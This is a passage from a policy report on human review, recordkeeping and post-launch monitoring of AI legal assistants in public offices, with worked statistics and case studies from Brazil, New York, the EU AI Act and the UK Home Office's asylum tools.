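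The spacing of the planted errors also matters. Reviewers who find an error in every fifth answer will probably read more carefully than those who normally find one in fifty, so the test would overstate how well they catch errors in normal work. At 500 answers a day, an office could plant ten errors daily, or 2% of the total, and reach 100 in two working weeks.

Most of the cost is staff time. If an expert needs 30 minutes to prepare each faulty answer and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on it, 100 faulty answers take 50 hours of expert time and 25 hours of reviewing. The expert time costs $4,000 at the $80 an hour assumed earlier. The correct answers add to this, and the reviewers' real cases have to wait. The office can reuse some of the material, but only until staff begin to recognise it.

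Staff may also feel that management is trying to trap them. An office can reduce this by announcing the practice in advance, though not the dates, and by reporting results for teams rather than individuals. If people fear punishment for a missed error, they may reject sound answers to protect themselves, which would raise f in the formula above.

A method that takes less work is to have two reviewers check the same real answers independently. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. A found 18 of B's 24 errors, which suggests that A catches 75% of errors. The estimated total is therefore 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 errors. Together the reviewers found 36, so both missed about four. This estimate assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same omissions, the real total is higher than estimated and their catch rates are lower.

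### What a course should teach

Reviewers need to practise on faulty answers from the assistant they use. General lessons on how language models work can explain why errors occur, but a benefits officer will not learn from them that this particular assistant tends to take the worker's objection for granted. The exercises below are a proposal based on errors described earlier.

| Subject | Exercise | What the officer has to do |
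|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Read ten real answers, some of them wrong in ways the office's tests have found | Name the fault in each wrong answer and accept the sound ones |
| Source checking | Check an answer that cites last year's savings limit | Find the version in force on the date of the claim |
| Missing facts | Review a finding of ineligibility after a pay cut, where the file mentions no objection | Refuse to adopt the finding and write the question for the worker |
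| When not to use the tool | Sort ten questions, including one on a topic the office has excluded | Send the excluded question to a person without trying the assistant first |
| Escalation | Handle two time limits that seem to conflict | Write a short referral to the right specialist, with her own view |

The sound answers in the first exercise matter because a course that shows only errors may teach officers to distrust everything, and the Los Angeles caseworkers already rejected a good deal of correct advice. John and colleagues propose a related approach for law students, called adversarial legal research, but they do not present it as proven.

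Officers also need repeated practice. The evaluation of Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles included a 14-week pilot in real work. Digital Government Hub reports that use tended to decline and that successful adoption required continuing support from the organisation. An officer who rarely uses the tool may forget its weak points within months of a course, and a new model may have different ones.

Green doubts that training can solve the problem, because research on earlier automated systems found that automation bias persisted despite training and instructions. That research did not study officials who check legal answers against sources, but it is still a good reason for an office to test whether its training works before counting it as a safeguard.

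### Faster work in Brazil

Gomes gives the most detailed account of a training programme, drawn from the two Brazilian internal control offices he managed. His 20-hour course is split into five four-hour classes, and the Federal District's School of Government offers it to all of the district's public servants. It covers the basics of generative AI, how to write prompts, the main platforms, their limits and risks, and their use in public service. Gomes tried versions of 12, 16 and 20 hours and found that staff could take courses of about this length alongside their normal duties.

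His method has four layers. In the first, staff learn how a model produces text, and in the second, how to instruct it. The third covers which parts of their own documents the model may prepare and where human review is mandatory. The fourth covers data protection, confidentiality and the duties of public administration. This training is more closely tied to the job than a general AI course would be.

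Work went faster after the training. At the health department's office, the average processing time fell by 18.2% between 2023 and 2024, from about 17.9 days to 14.7. At the economic development department's office, it fell by 50% in 2025, and the number of technical reports rose by 85%. The figures come from the government's electronic case system, so outsiders can verify them.

They do not show that training caused the improvement, because there was no comparable office without training. A decree of October 2023 also set up a new advisory office to handle cases at the health department, two months before the year that Gomes counts as the result. The comparison year was unusual too. In August 2023, a batch of delayed cases arrived from another department, and staff had to work on their days off to finish them before the legal deadline. Processing times might have fallen in 2024 without any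 AI.

The Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues shows how misleading it can be to compare a tool's results with the historical record. The fact-finding tool they tested did substantially better than that record and the adjudicators liked it, so by the usual standards the agency would have had grounds to adopt it. But comparison with weeks when the adjudicators worked without the tool showed no overall improvement, although the tool may have made their work more consistent with one another's.

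The Brazilian figures do not measure error detection either, since Gomes does not report how many errors reviewers found or missed. If staffing stayed the same while the number of reports rose by 85%, each report received little more than half the working time it had before. The AI may have saved that time in drafting, or reviewers may have read less carefully, and processing times do not show which explanation is right.

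### Compulsory training in New York and the AI Act

New York's court system requires everyone who works in it, including judges, to take AI training. According to Williams, who works for one of the state's appellate courts, the court system also classes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research in its 2025 Interim AI Policy, because they may invent citations and analysis. This gives staff a clear rule on when not to use such tools, whereas many training programmes leave that decision to individual judgment.

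The policy is less helpful about tools that the courts do allow. The court system's technology division has to approve them, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular task. An employee could easily assume that an approved research tool gives reliable answers. A course should explain the difference, and the office should attach a list of permitted tasks to each approval.

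A separate rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers people who file documents with the courts. It includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. If a judge adopts it, anyone who uses AI, including people without a lawyer, must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the filing carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material.

Williams objects that nobody has supplied the information these duties require. A judge or a legal aid lawyer can learn to check a citation in an afternoon, since legal databases offer tools for that. But no course can teach a product's error rate on a given task if nobody has measured it. New York's official documents call for error rates and lists of tools not to use, but legal aid programmes are told to track their own errors and judges have to devise their own tests. A public office should not leave this work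 to individual officers. It can run the tests centrally and give officers the results during training.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They had to take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which they used the system, and those it affected. Offices should plan their training from the consolidated text of the Act, which includes the 2026 Omnibus, because many training materials still quote the original wording.

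The 2024 text did not prescribe a number of training hours, an examination or a minimum catch rate. An office could therefore have held a general lecture and kept the attendance list without knowing whether its reviewers could find a missing exception. For high-risk systems, Article 14 adds that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but overseers who are aware of it may still fail to resist it.

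An office can test its training course by randomly assigning officers to take it now or in two months. Before the second group starts, everyone reviews the same set of answers, some sound and some with planted errors. Suppose each group has 20 officers and each officer sees ten faulty answers. If the trained group catches 65% of them and the other group 50%, training plausibly improves detection by about 5 to 25 percentage points. The true range is somewhat wider because one officer's ten judgments tend to be similar.

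The office should also compare how many sound answers each group rejected. If the trained officers caught more errors only because they rejected more answers overall, the course made them more suspicious but no better at telling sound answers from faulty ones. A questionnaire about their confidence would not show this.

### Time, authority and targets

A trained reviewer still needs time to apply her training. If a full check takes 15 minutes, she can complete 28 in a seven-hour day. A target of 60 answers a day leaves her seven minutes for each, so she will have to skip part of the check. She is most likely to skip looking for exceptions, because it takes longest and nobody can see from the file that she left it out. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes the Michigan researcher: "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule". The senior tax official in the Delhi case gave a similar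 excuse.

An office can set a realistic target by timing full checks during its trial. If full checks take so long that they cancel the savings that justified the assistant, the office should limit the tool to questions that need less checking rather than shorten the checks.

A reviewer's authority affects what she does after finding a fault. She must be able to reject an answer without her manager's permission and without writing a longer justification than she would for accepting it. Otherwise, agreeing is always easier. The way an office assigns blame can also encourage agreement. If officers can blame the assistant for errors they make by following it, but are solely responsible for the result when they override it, they have a personal reason to follow it even when they have doubts.

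Productivity targets can discourage escalation too. If managers count only closed cases, an officer who keeps a case open to ask a worker whether he objected to a pay cut looks less productive than a colleague who accepts the assistant's finding and closes the case. Counting a justified request for facts or a referral as completed work would remove the incentive to avoid these steps.

Setting reviewers a target for corrections, to make them prove they are paying attention, would encourage them to change sound answers. A low correction rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the assistant rarely errs or that its reviewers have stopped reading. The office can tell which by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

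## What must be recorded and kept?

When a worker appeals against a refusal and wants to know what the officer relied on, the office needs a record made when the decision was made. Planting errors doesn't provide this, because it only shows the office how well its reviewers work in general.

### Three reasons to keep a record

An office keeps records to explain a decision to the person affected, to audit the tool and to preserve the public record. Each purpose requires different records, kept for a different length of time.

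| Purpose | What the office needs | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | The evidence, the answer the officer relied on, her own reasons and the letter | Until the time for appeals, court claims and reopening the case has passed |
| Auditing the tool | A broad sample of questions and answers, with model and source versions and reviewers' corrections | Long enough to compare one version of the tool with the next |
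| Preserving the public record | Final decisions, internal rulings, and the papers on buying, testing and approving the tool | As long as the archive's retention schedule requires, sometimes permanently |

The worker needs the officer's reasons, which the law usually requires her to give anyway, and the evidence behind them. The model's settings are of little use to him.

An auditor also needs the answers officers rejected. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and officers reject 60 of the wrong ones. If the office keeps only the answers officers used, the auditor finds 40 errors in 940 answers and puts the error rate at about 4% instead of 10%.

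### What makes an answer reconstructable

To reconstruct an answer and what happened to it, an office needs:

- the question as the officer typed it, with earlier messages in the same conversation and any documents she attached;
- the full answer as she saw it, including citations and warnings;
- the passages that the search retrieved, with the version and date of each;
- the model's name and version, its settings, and the office's standing instructions to it;
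- the date and time;
- the reviewer's changes and her reasons, or a note that she accepted the answer unchanged;
- any escalation, with the name of the person who settled the question and the ruling;
- the final decision, with a case number that links it to everything else.

The office can store each edition of its document collection once and note in each record which passages the assistant used. A web link to the guidance is not enough, because it may lead to a later version. Software can capture nearly everything else on the list, but the officer has to write her own reasons. One sentence naming the provision she checked is often sufficient.

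The text takes up little space. An office that handles 500 queries a day, 250 working days a year, creates 125,000 records a year. If each takes 50 kilobytes, a year's records fill about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. It costs more to protect the records, search them and remove confidential details before release.

### Why asking again may give a different answer

An office that keeps only the question may not be able to recover the answer, because entering the same question again can produce a different answer. The US Department of the Interior (2026) also warns of this in its policy on generative AI.

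A later inspector may also be testing a different system under the same name. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that suppliers update a model's weights, safety layers and instructions after release, and that the organisations using it change their document collections and prompts.

Repeating the officer's question can mislead an investigator even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose the system gives the wrong conclusion once in 15 attempts on average, and the officer happened to get a wrong one. If the investigator repeats the question ten times, there is about a 50% chance ((14/15)¹⁰) that every answer will be right. He might then conclude that the officer misread the screen.

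The saved answer is the only dependable evidence of what the officer saw. Asking the model later why it gave that answer doesn't help, because it will generate a new explanation. An office that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep copies of the model and the old document collection in case the supplier withdraws the model, but repeated runs may still give different answers.

### An appeal two years after the refusal

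Suppose the officer in the pay-cut case refuses the claim, and a tribunal hears the worker's appeal two years later. In her refusal letter, the officer wrote, "You did not object to the reduction in your pay." The worker replies that he complained to his manager the same day. Since the refusal, the supplier has withdrawn the model, and the office has amended its guide to say that a spoken complaint counts as an objection.

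| Point in dispute | With the full record | With only the final letter |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence did the officer have about an objection? | None in her question or the attached file; the assistant supplied the finding | Unknown |
| What guidance did she use? | The passage from the old guide, with its date | Unknown, unless somebody kept the old guide and can show that she used it |
| Did she use an AI legal assistant? | Yes, with the model version and the time | Unknown, unless she remembers |
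| How did she check the answer? | She accepted it unchanged, gave no source and did not escalate it | The letter shows only that she signed it |
| Might other claimants have the same problem? | Staff can search for similar findings without evidence | Staff would have to reopen old refusals one by one |

The full record does not prove that the worker objected, so he or his manager still has to give evidence about that. The record also cannot show why the model wrote the sentence, or whether the officer read a source that she forgot to note.

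The worker may not need the record to win his appeal. Many tribunals decide the facts afresh, so they can believe his account and allow it on the letter alone. The office would then correct his case without learning that the assistant had invented a finding, and other workers with the same problem might never appeal. A full record can also protect an officer who did her work properly, for example by showing that she had the worker's written acceptance of the new pay in front of her.

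### Are prompts and answers official records?

National archives decide which records public bodies may destroy. The United States and Australia both published new guidance on AI in late summer 2026, based on different definitions.

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* on 21 August, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under NARA's guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether material counts as a record depends largely on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system. Search results that nobody uses are probably not records, while outputs that an agency saves in its own system and uses for official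 business probably are.

In the pay-cut case, the officer relied on the assistant's answer, which is a strong reason to treat it as a record. But NARA lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency might therefore delete the assistant's answer once the refusal letter is finished, and lose the evidence needed for the appeal. It has good grounds to keep the answer, since NARA also expects records policies to protect the legal rights of the people affected. The memo would be more useful to benefits offices if it included an example like this one.

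The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that agencies create or receive as Commonwealth records, but allows them to destroy most of it when they no longer need it. They must keep outputs that they rely on as evidence of a recommendation or decision, and any prompts needed to show how those outputs came about. The more an agency relies on AI in decisions, the more supporting material it must keep, possibly including source data, test results and system logs. The agency should reconsider whether a technology is suitable if it cannot preserve enough evidence.

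In the United Kingdom, the general rules are in a code of practice under section 46 of the Freedom of Information Act. The National Archives' *Introduction to the Section 46 Code and Maturity Assessment Tool* describes it as guidance on creating, managing, keeping and disposing of records. In a May 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a minister confirmed that the code covers government use of language models. She added that whether departments keep the information, and for how long, "will vary depending on the technology used". The technology is a weak basis for a retention rule, because a claimant who is refused needs the same evidence whichever product the officer used.

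| Material | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that nobody used | Probably not a record | A record that the agency can usually destroy when no longer needed | The department's own retention policy decides |
| An answer the officer relied on for a refusal | Probably a record | A record to keep, with the prompt if it is needed as evidence | The general code applies |
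| A chat history left in the tool | Not a record merely because the tool retains it | Usually low value, with a fixed deletion period | Open to freedom-of-information requests while the department holds it |

The Australian archives also warn that AI tools usually lack proper recordkeeping functions. The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* tells public authorities to copy records from these tools into their existing recordkeeping systems. An office that leaves its only copy of a record in the assistant depends on the supplier's deletion settings.

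### The AI Act's six months

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the public body that uses the system. Under Article 18, the provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

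Like the other high-risk duties, these apply to benefits, asylum and justice systems only from December 2027. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the original date of August 2026.

Six months would be too short for the appeal described above. The Act sets six months only as a minimum and allows other EU or national law to set a different period, so an office can follow a longer national rule for case files without breaching the Act. However, data protection law requires the office to have a reason for keeping personal data longer. A pending appeal or an open appeal period is a good reason, but possible future interest in the logs is not.

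There is a bigger gap in the rules on what the log must contain. Article 12 requires the logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies minimum contents in detail only for certain biometric systems. A supplier could argue that a log of times, users and error messages is enough, although it would not contain the assistant's answer. These logging duties do not apply to an assistant that is exempt because it only does preparatory research.

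Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a listed high-risk system played in a decision. The right applies when a body bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the system's output, and the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A body that had deleted the output would struggle to explain its role. An office should therefore use the list above to specify what its records contain, instead of relying on the product's own log.

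### Freedom-of-information requests for chat logs

Journalists and members of the public have begun to request officials' conversations with chatbots. The results have depended heavily on how they worded the request and how the authority had stored the material.

In January 2025, somebody asked for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) confirmed that the department held relevant information but refused the request. Kyle's account mixed personal and official conversations, and separating them would have exceeded the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. The department advised the requester to ask instead for a plain-text copy of Kyle's official prompts and the replies, which it could extract from another file in the same export.

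New Scientist made a narrower request of this kind and obtained the material. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what words such as "antimatter" meant. The Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) reports that Irish lawyers cited the release when they warned that Ireland's FOI act could cover officials' use of such tools.

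Other requests to the same department failed:

- **Four other ministers.** The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held their official prompts and answers but withheld them all. Material that it considered exempt was scattered through a large volume of text, so it classed the request as "vexatious" because of the burden.
- **Ministers across government.** The department could not even confirm within the cost limit whether it held any records. It suggested naming a minister, a chatbot and a range of dates.
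- **The department's own staff.** The department refused this request as well.

The 24-hour limit is easy to reach. An official who needs two minutes to sort each conversation can sort 720 in that time. If an office receives 500 queries a day, sorting two days of records would exceed the limit unless staff could search them by case, date or subject.

Cities in Washington state released far more. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes thousands of pages of logs obtained by two local news organisations. In one log, an assistant to Bellingham's mayor asked ChatGPT to draft a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation. Reporters compared the final letter with ChatGPT's draft and found that about half of the letter's sentences matched it fully or in part. An auditor could use the same comparison to see how much officers change an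 assistant's drafts. Not every city could respond quickly, and OPB's *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025) reports that Seattle was releasing its logs in instalments.

An authority can also reply that it has nothing to release. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, December 2025), Britain's Information Commissioner accepted that the Home Office probably held none of the information a requester had asked for about the use of ChatGPT. Several departments told New Scientist that they kept no record of the prompts civil servants typed into Redbox, the government's internal chatbot. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, called this surprising in the firm's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). He acknowledged that courts have not required public bodies to keep records before archiving,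 but considered it good practice to keep material that officials may have relied on.

The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* advises that work-related AI output and the prompts behind it fall under the Freedom of Information Act if the authority holds them. If the tool keeps past conversations, staff must search them when answering a request. The authority can't withhold an AI answer on the grounds that it is inaccurate, but it can explain its doubts to the requester.

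### The case against keeping everything

Keeping every log forever because of these requests would be a mistake, and the National Archives of Australia specifically warns against it. Excess records cost money, expose sensitive information for longer, slow down information requests and make the important records harder to find.

A question about sickness benefit may include personal data such as a diagnosis, a family dispute and an employer's name. An office that copies the question into a log creates a second file on the claimant, who may not know it exists. Removing the claimant's name may not make the record anonymous, because a colleague could still recognise the claimant from the employer, the dates and the exact pay cut.

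**Legal privilege** protects confidential communications between an office and its lawyers from disclosure in court, and often from information requests. If an officer pastes a lawyer's opinion into the assistant, the log holds a copy that more people may be able to open. Staff could release it by accident, or an opponent could argue that the advice is no longer confidential. How privilege applies to exchanges with AI tools is not yet settled in many places, so an office needs local legal advice before it allows such use.

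A central log is an attractive target for attackers because it brings together details from thousands of claims. The Australian archives advise agencies to treat AI output from sensitive sources as sensitively as the sources themselves. Agencies should treat the log the same way.

Logging may lead some officers to avoid the tool because they don't want a manager to see that they asked a basic question. NARA's example of a log becoming a federal record is an agency using it to investigate an employee. If officers switch to a chatbot on their phones, the office loses both the record and control over claimants' data.

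There is little evidence on how often this happens. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, used ChatGPT for background research in a personal capacity but not for ministerial work. It does not indicate that he was avoiding a log. Moving work to a private account might not keep it from the public, since the department treated the official conversations in Kyle's mixed account as information it held.

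### Keeping records by consequence

An office can meet most of these objections by basing what it keeps on how officers use the answer. The retention periods below are a proposal, and any longer period in national law takes priority.

| Use of the answer | What the office keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Background research that no case uses | The automatic log | 60 days, or at least six months for a high-risk system in the EU |
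| A routine letter that is easy to correct | The question, the answer and the source the officer checked | As long as the case file |
| A refusal, penalty, repayment demand or advice about a deadline | The full record | Until every appeal, court claim and reopening period has ended |
| A public chatbot's answer | A log without direct identifiers, and a numbered copy for the user | Long enough to cover the deadlines and claims the chatbot deals with |

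The numbered copy matters because a citizen who relied on a wrong answer may otherwise have only a screenshot to prove it.

The software should copy the relevant exchange into the case file when the officer signs the decision. If staff have to copy it by hand later, the log may already be gone. The British regulator deletes all prompts and responses from its general office assistant after seven days, according to the ICO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Seven days may be reasonable for tidying up emails, but it would be too short for a benefits office that relied on the log alone, because many claimants would not yet have decided whether to appeal.

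Before the automatic log expires, the office can draw a random sample for auditors, replace names with codes and remove details the audit does not need. It must also be able to stop deletion when an appeal, inquiry or information request arrives. In the United Kingdom, deliberately destroying requested information to prevent its release can be a criminal offence.

Access to records should depend on a person's job. An officer can open the records of her own cases, and an auditor can see the coded sample. A manager who wants to read one employee's questions should need a written reason and a second person's approval, and the system should log the access. Staff have less reason to avoid the tool if the office publishes this rule before launch and does not use ordinary questions to assess performance. The office should also store separately any exchanges that contain legal advice.

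The supplier's contract determines whether any of this is possible. The Australian archives want contracts to specify who owns the data and who must keep or delete it. An office should also require:

- export of every item in the full record, in a format that staff can read and search without the supplier's software;
- notice before the supplier withdraws or replaces a model, with time to export what the office needs;
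- the power to suspend deletion, and proof of deletion when the retention period ends;
- continued access to records if the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business.

A right to export helps little if the office cannot use the files. Kyle's department had an export of his conversations but calculated that it could not process one of the files within 24 hours. Before launch, the office should export a trial case and give it to someone who has never used the assistant. If that person cannot tell what the officer asked, what she saw and why she decided as she did, the office should fix the export before approving the system.

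## How is the assistant monitored after launch?

The logs an office uses to reconstruct a single answer can also show whether answers in general are getting worse. The assistant's performance can change over time, which engineers call drift, even if nobody at the office has altered the software.

### Four sources of drift

Each source of drift needs its own check, because a check that reveals one can miss the others.

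| What changes | Example | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | The new version takes a worker's objection to a pay cut for granted | Re-run the test set | Questions unlike those in the set |
| The law or guidance changes | The savings limit for a benefit rises on 1 January | Update the sources and re-run the affected questions | Changes that nobody at the office noticed |
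| Users ask different questions | A factory closes, and hundreds of people ask about redundancy | Mark a random sample of live answers | Problems with rare topics |
| Reviewers grow less careful | After months of sound answers, officers stop opening the sources | Measure how many planted errors they catch | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

**When the model changes**, the office should compare results question by question. Suppose the assistant gets 270 of 300 test questions right both before and after an update. The new version may still get 15 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 15 right that the old one got wrong. If the questions it now gets wrong concern appeal deadlines, the update has made the assistant more dangerous.

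The office should run the same test after any change to the assistant's standing instructions or search software. Suppliers may also make unannounced changes, so it helps to run about 30 of the questions every week. Some answers will vary by chance, so the office has to measure that normal variation first.

**When the law changes**, the test set goes out of date along with the sources. If the savings limit rises from €10,000 to €12,000 and nobody corrects the reference answer, markers will accept the old figure and reject the new one. A lawyer should correct the reference answers before anyone re-runs the questions. The old text has to stay in the collection, marked with the dates it was in force, because it still governs earlier claims. If these updates aren't finished when the new rule takes effect, the office should close the topic until they are.

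**New kinds of question** appear only in live use. Each month, staff can compare the mix of topics in users' questions with that in the test set, and add examples of whatever is missing.

**A decline in the quality of review** is easy to mistake for a decline in the assistant. Markers can distinguish the two by judging each sampled answer twice, once as the assistant wrote it and once as it left the office. If 5% of the assistant's answers are still faulty but the share that leave the office faulty has risen from 2% to 4%, the reviewers are catching fewer errors. However, a sample of 150 would contain only seven or eight faulty answers, so planting errors measures the reviewers' catch rate more reliably.

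### How many live answers to mark

Suppose an assistant's normal error rate is 5%, and the office wants to know if it has doubled to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. A standard formula gives the number of randomly chosen answers it needs:

n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 150

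The figure 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection. The square roots reflect how much samples vary by chance.

The office must set its alarm at a whole number of faulty answers. With an alarm at 12 out of 150, it would detect the doubling 83% of the time but have a false alarm in about 7% of samples. With an alarm at 13, the figures are 75% and 4%. The calculation also assumes that the normal rate of 5% is known. If that rate comes from a small test, the office needs a larger sample.

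The number of answers depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Rise in the error rate | Random answers needed |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 15% | About 45 |
| From 5% to 10% | About 150 |
| From 5% to 7% | About 820 |
| From 1% to 2%, for example for harmful errors only | About 790 |

These samples represent the office's questions as a whole. If a tenth of questions concern housing, a sample of 150 contains only about 15 housing questions. To detect a doubling in each of five subjects, the office would need 150 answers from each, or 750 in total. Five separate tests would also produce at least one false alarm in about 23% of months (1 − 0.95⁵). Reducing that to about 5% would take roughly 230 answers per subject. A smaller office could mark one subject thoroughly each month, starting with those where mistakes do the most harm.

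The sample must be random and include answers that officers rejected. If staff choose the answers, they will probably pick ones that look odd, and the result will not show how often errors occur.

Sampling is also slow. An assistant that gives 500 answers a day gives about 10,000 in a month of 20 working days. If its error rate doubles from 5% to 10% on the first day, it will give about 500 extra faulty answers before the month's sample is complete. The office should therefore test known changes before they take effect and use sampling to find unexpected ones.

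### Why complaints are a poor substitute

Waiting for complaints costs much less than marking 150 answers a month, but people complain only about errors they notice. A claimant who never hears of an exception won't report that the assistant left it out. Someone who wrongly receives money won't report the error, at least until the office asks for the money back. An officer who has accepted a false statement has no reason to report it either.

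Complaints would be a weak signal even if the share of affected people who complain stayed constant. In the example above, 5% of 10,000 answers is 500 faulty answers a month. If one affected person in 100 complains, the office receives about five complaints a month, or about ten if the error rate doubles. Counts this small vary so much by chance that an alarm set at ten complaints would miss the doubling in nearly half of months. In practice the share also changes, since publicity or an easier form can increase complaints without any change in the answers.

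Complaints are still useful for finding faults that the testers had not thought of. Staff can add each confirmed fault to the test set.

### The Home Office pilots

The British Home Office's experience shows how monitoring can change between a pilot and full use. The Home Office has two AI tools for asylum work. Asylum Policy Search, the AI legal assistant introduced earlier, searches official notes on applicants' countries. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The second tool handles the applicant's own evidence, but its summaries can also be incomplete.

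The Home Office tested the tools separately in 2024, in different offices:

| | Summarisation tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool, and without | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool, and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Check of accuracy | Specialists read every summary and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete | Users reported their own confidence |
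| Users' confidence | 23% were not fully confident in the summaries | 79% were confident that answers matched the notes, and 5% were not |
| Survey responses | 26 | 39 |

When the government announced the rollout in April 2025, it said the technology could save up to an hour per case, according to *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* by the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a British information service. That figure adds together the savings from the two tools, but no pilot measured both tools together. Staff also recorded their own times.

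The confidence figures come from very few people. If the 23% refers to the 26 survey responses, it means about six users, and the 5% for the search tool means two. Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a user who overlooks an omission may still be confident.

A more serious limitation is that specialists removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them. The pilot therefore could not show how caseworkers handle summaries that omit part of the applicant's account, the situation that matters most after launch.

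The Home Office also concluded that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions, because reviewers approved similar proportions of decisions made with and without the tools. It didn't publish the number of decisions reviewed. If about half of decisions are normally satisfactory, an evaluation needs roughly 1,200 decisions with the tool and 1,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points. The two pilots together logged fewer than 1,000 cases, so they could easily have missed a drop of that size.

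The evaluation disclosed many of its limits. It recommended fixing the known faults before full rollout, monitoring continuously in the early stages, and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

### What monitoring followed the rollout

All asylum decision-makers had access to the search tool by July 2025. In April 2026, Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. Staff could report problems to a dedicated inbox, and Norris said the department logged every question and could audit the logs. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The country notes and the tool's users continue to change, so earlier test results become less informative over time.

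The summarisation tool came into use on 27 April 2026, about 18 months after its second pilot ended. The next day, Norris told Parliament that the approach to evaluation and feedback was still "being set out". The Home Office was therefore still designing the monitoring when caseworkers began to rely on the summaries.

Much of what the public knows about these checks comes from the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. It worked with two members of Parliament to obtain written answers and letters from ministers, and it also made freedom-of-information requests.

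In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. EIN reported that they concluded aspects of the Home Office's use of AI were likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants were not told about it. The opinion starts from the rule that a decision-maker must consider all material facts. Both Home Office tools can filter out a crucial fact, and applicants cannot correct the error because they never see the output.

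The barristers found too little information on what the Home Office counted as accurate for the summarisation tool, and no objective measurement of accuracy for the search tool. They also identified possible breaches of data protection law and the public sector equality duty, and judged that the department had failed, or might have failed, to follow the government's own AI Playbook in significant respects.

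The criticism of the search tool is hard to dispute, since the published evaluation reports only what users thought of its accuracy. The conclusion about unlawfulness is less certain, because the opinion is advice to a campaigning client, written from public information, and a court with the full evidence could disagree.

### What the October 2026 findings show

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. It found no quality checks on the text the search tool generates.

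The 0.3% is an estimate because specialists checked 203 summaries, but the Home Office has not disclosed how many the tool produced. Illingworth (2026) explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the group's figure for the department's average caseload, 17,515 cases a month, implies about 70,000 cases over four months.

A small percentage of summaries can still be a useful sample, because precision depends mainly on how many are checked. The 203 summaries are enough to estimate a rough overall failure rate if specialists chose them at random. In the first review, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Sampling error alone would put the true failure rate between 17% and 28% for the first review, and between 11% and 20% for the final result.

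However, the sample is too small to reveal much about particular groups. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that a model may be less accurate when it summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English. If 5% of the people in the sample had spoken a particular language, the specialists would have checked about ten of their summaries.

Both results are higher than the 9% from the pilot, but they do not prove that the tool got worse. The Open Rights Group acknowledges that it is unclear how specialists decided what counted as a failure. According to Illingworth, who read the department's replies, the marking form has five criteria and a summary can fail on only two:

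- It is not useful for getting oriented in the case.
- It scores 2 or less for factual consistency.

Specialists also score a summary's relevance, including whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make the summary fail. In the pilot, by contrast, summaries were removed for missing information. The live failure rate may therefore understate how many summaries are incomplete.

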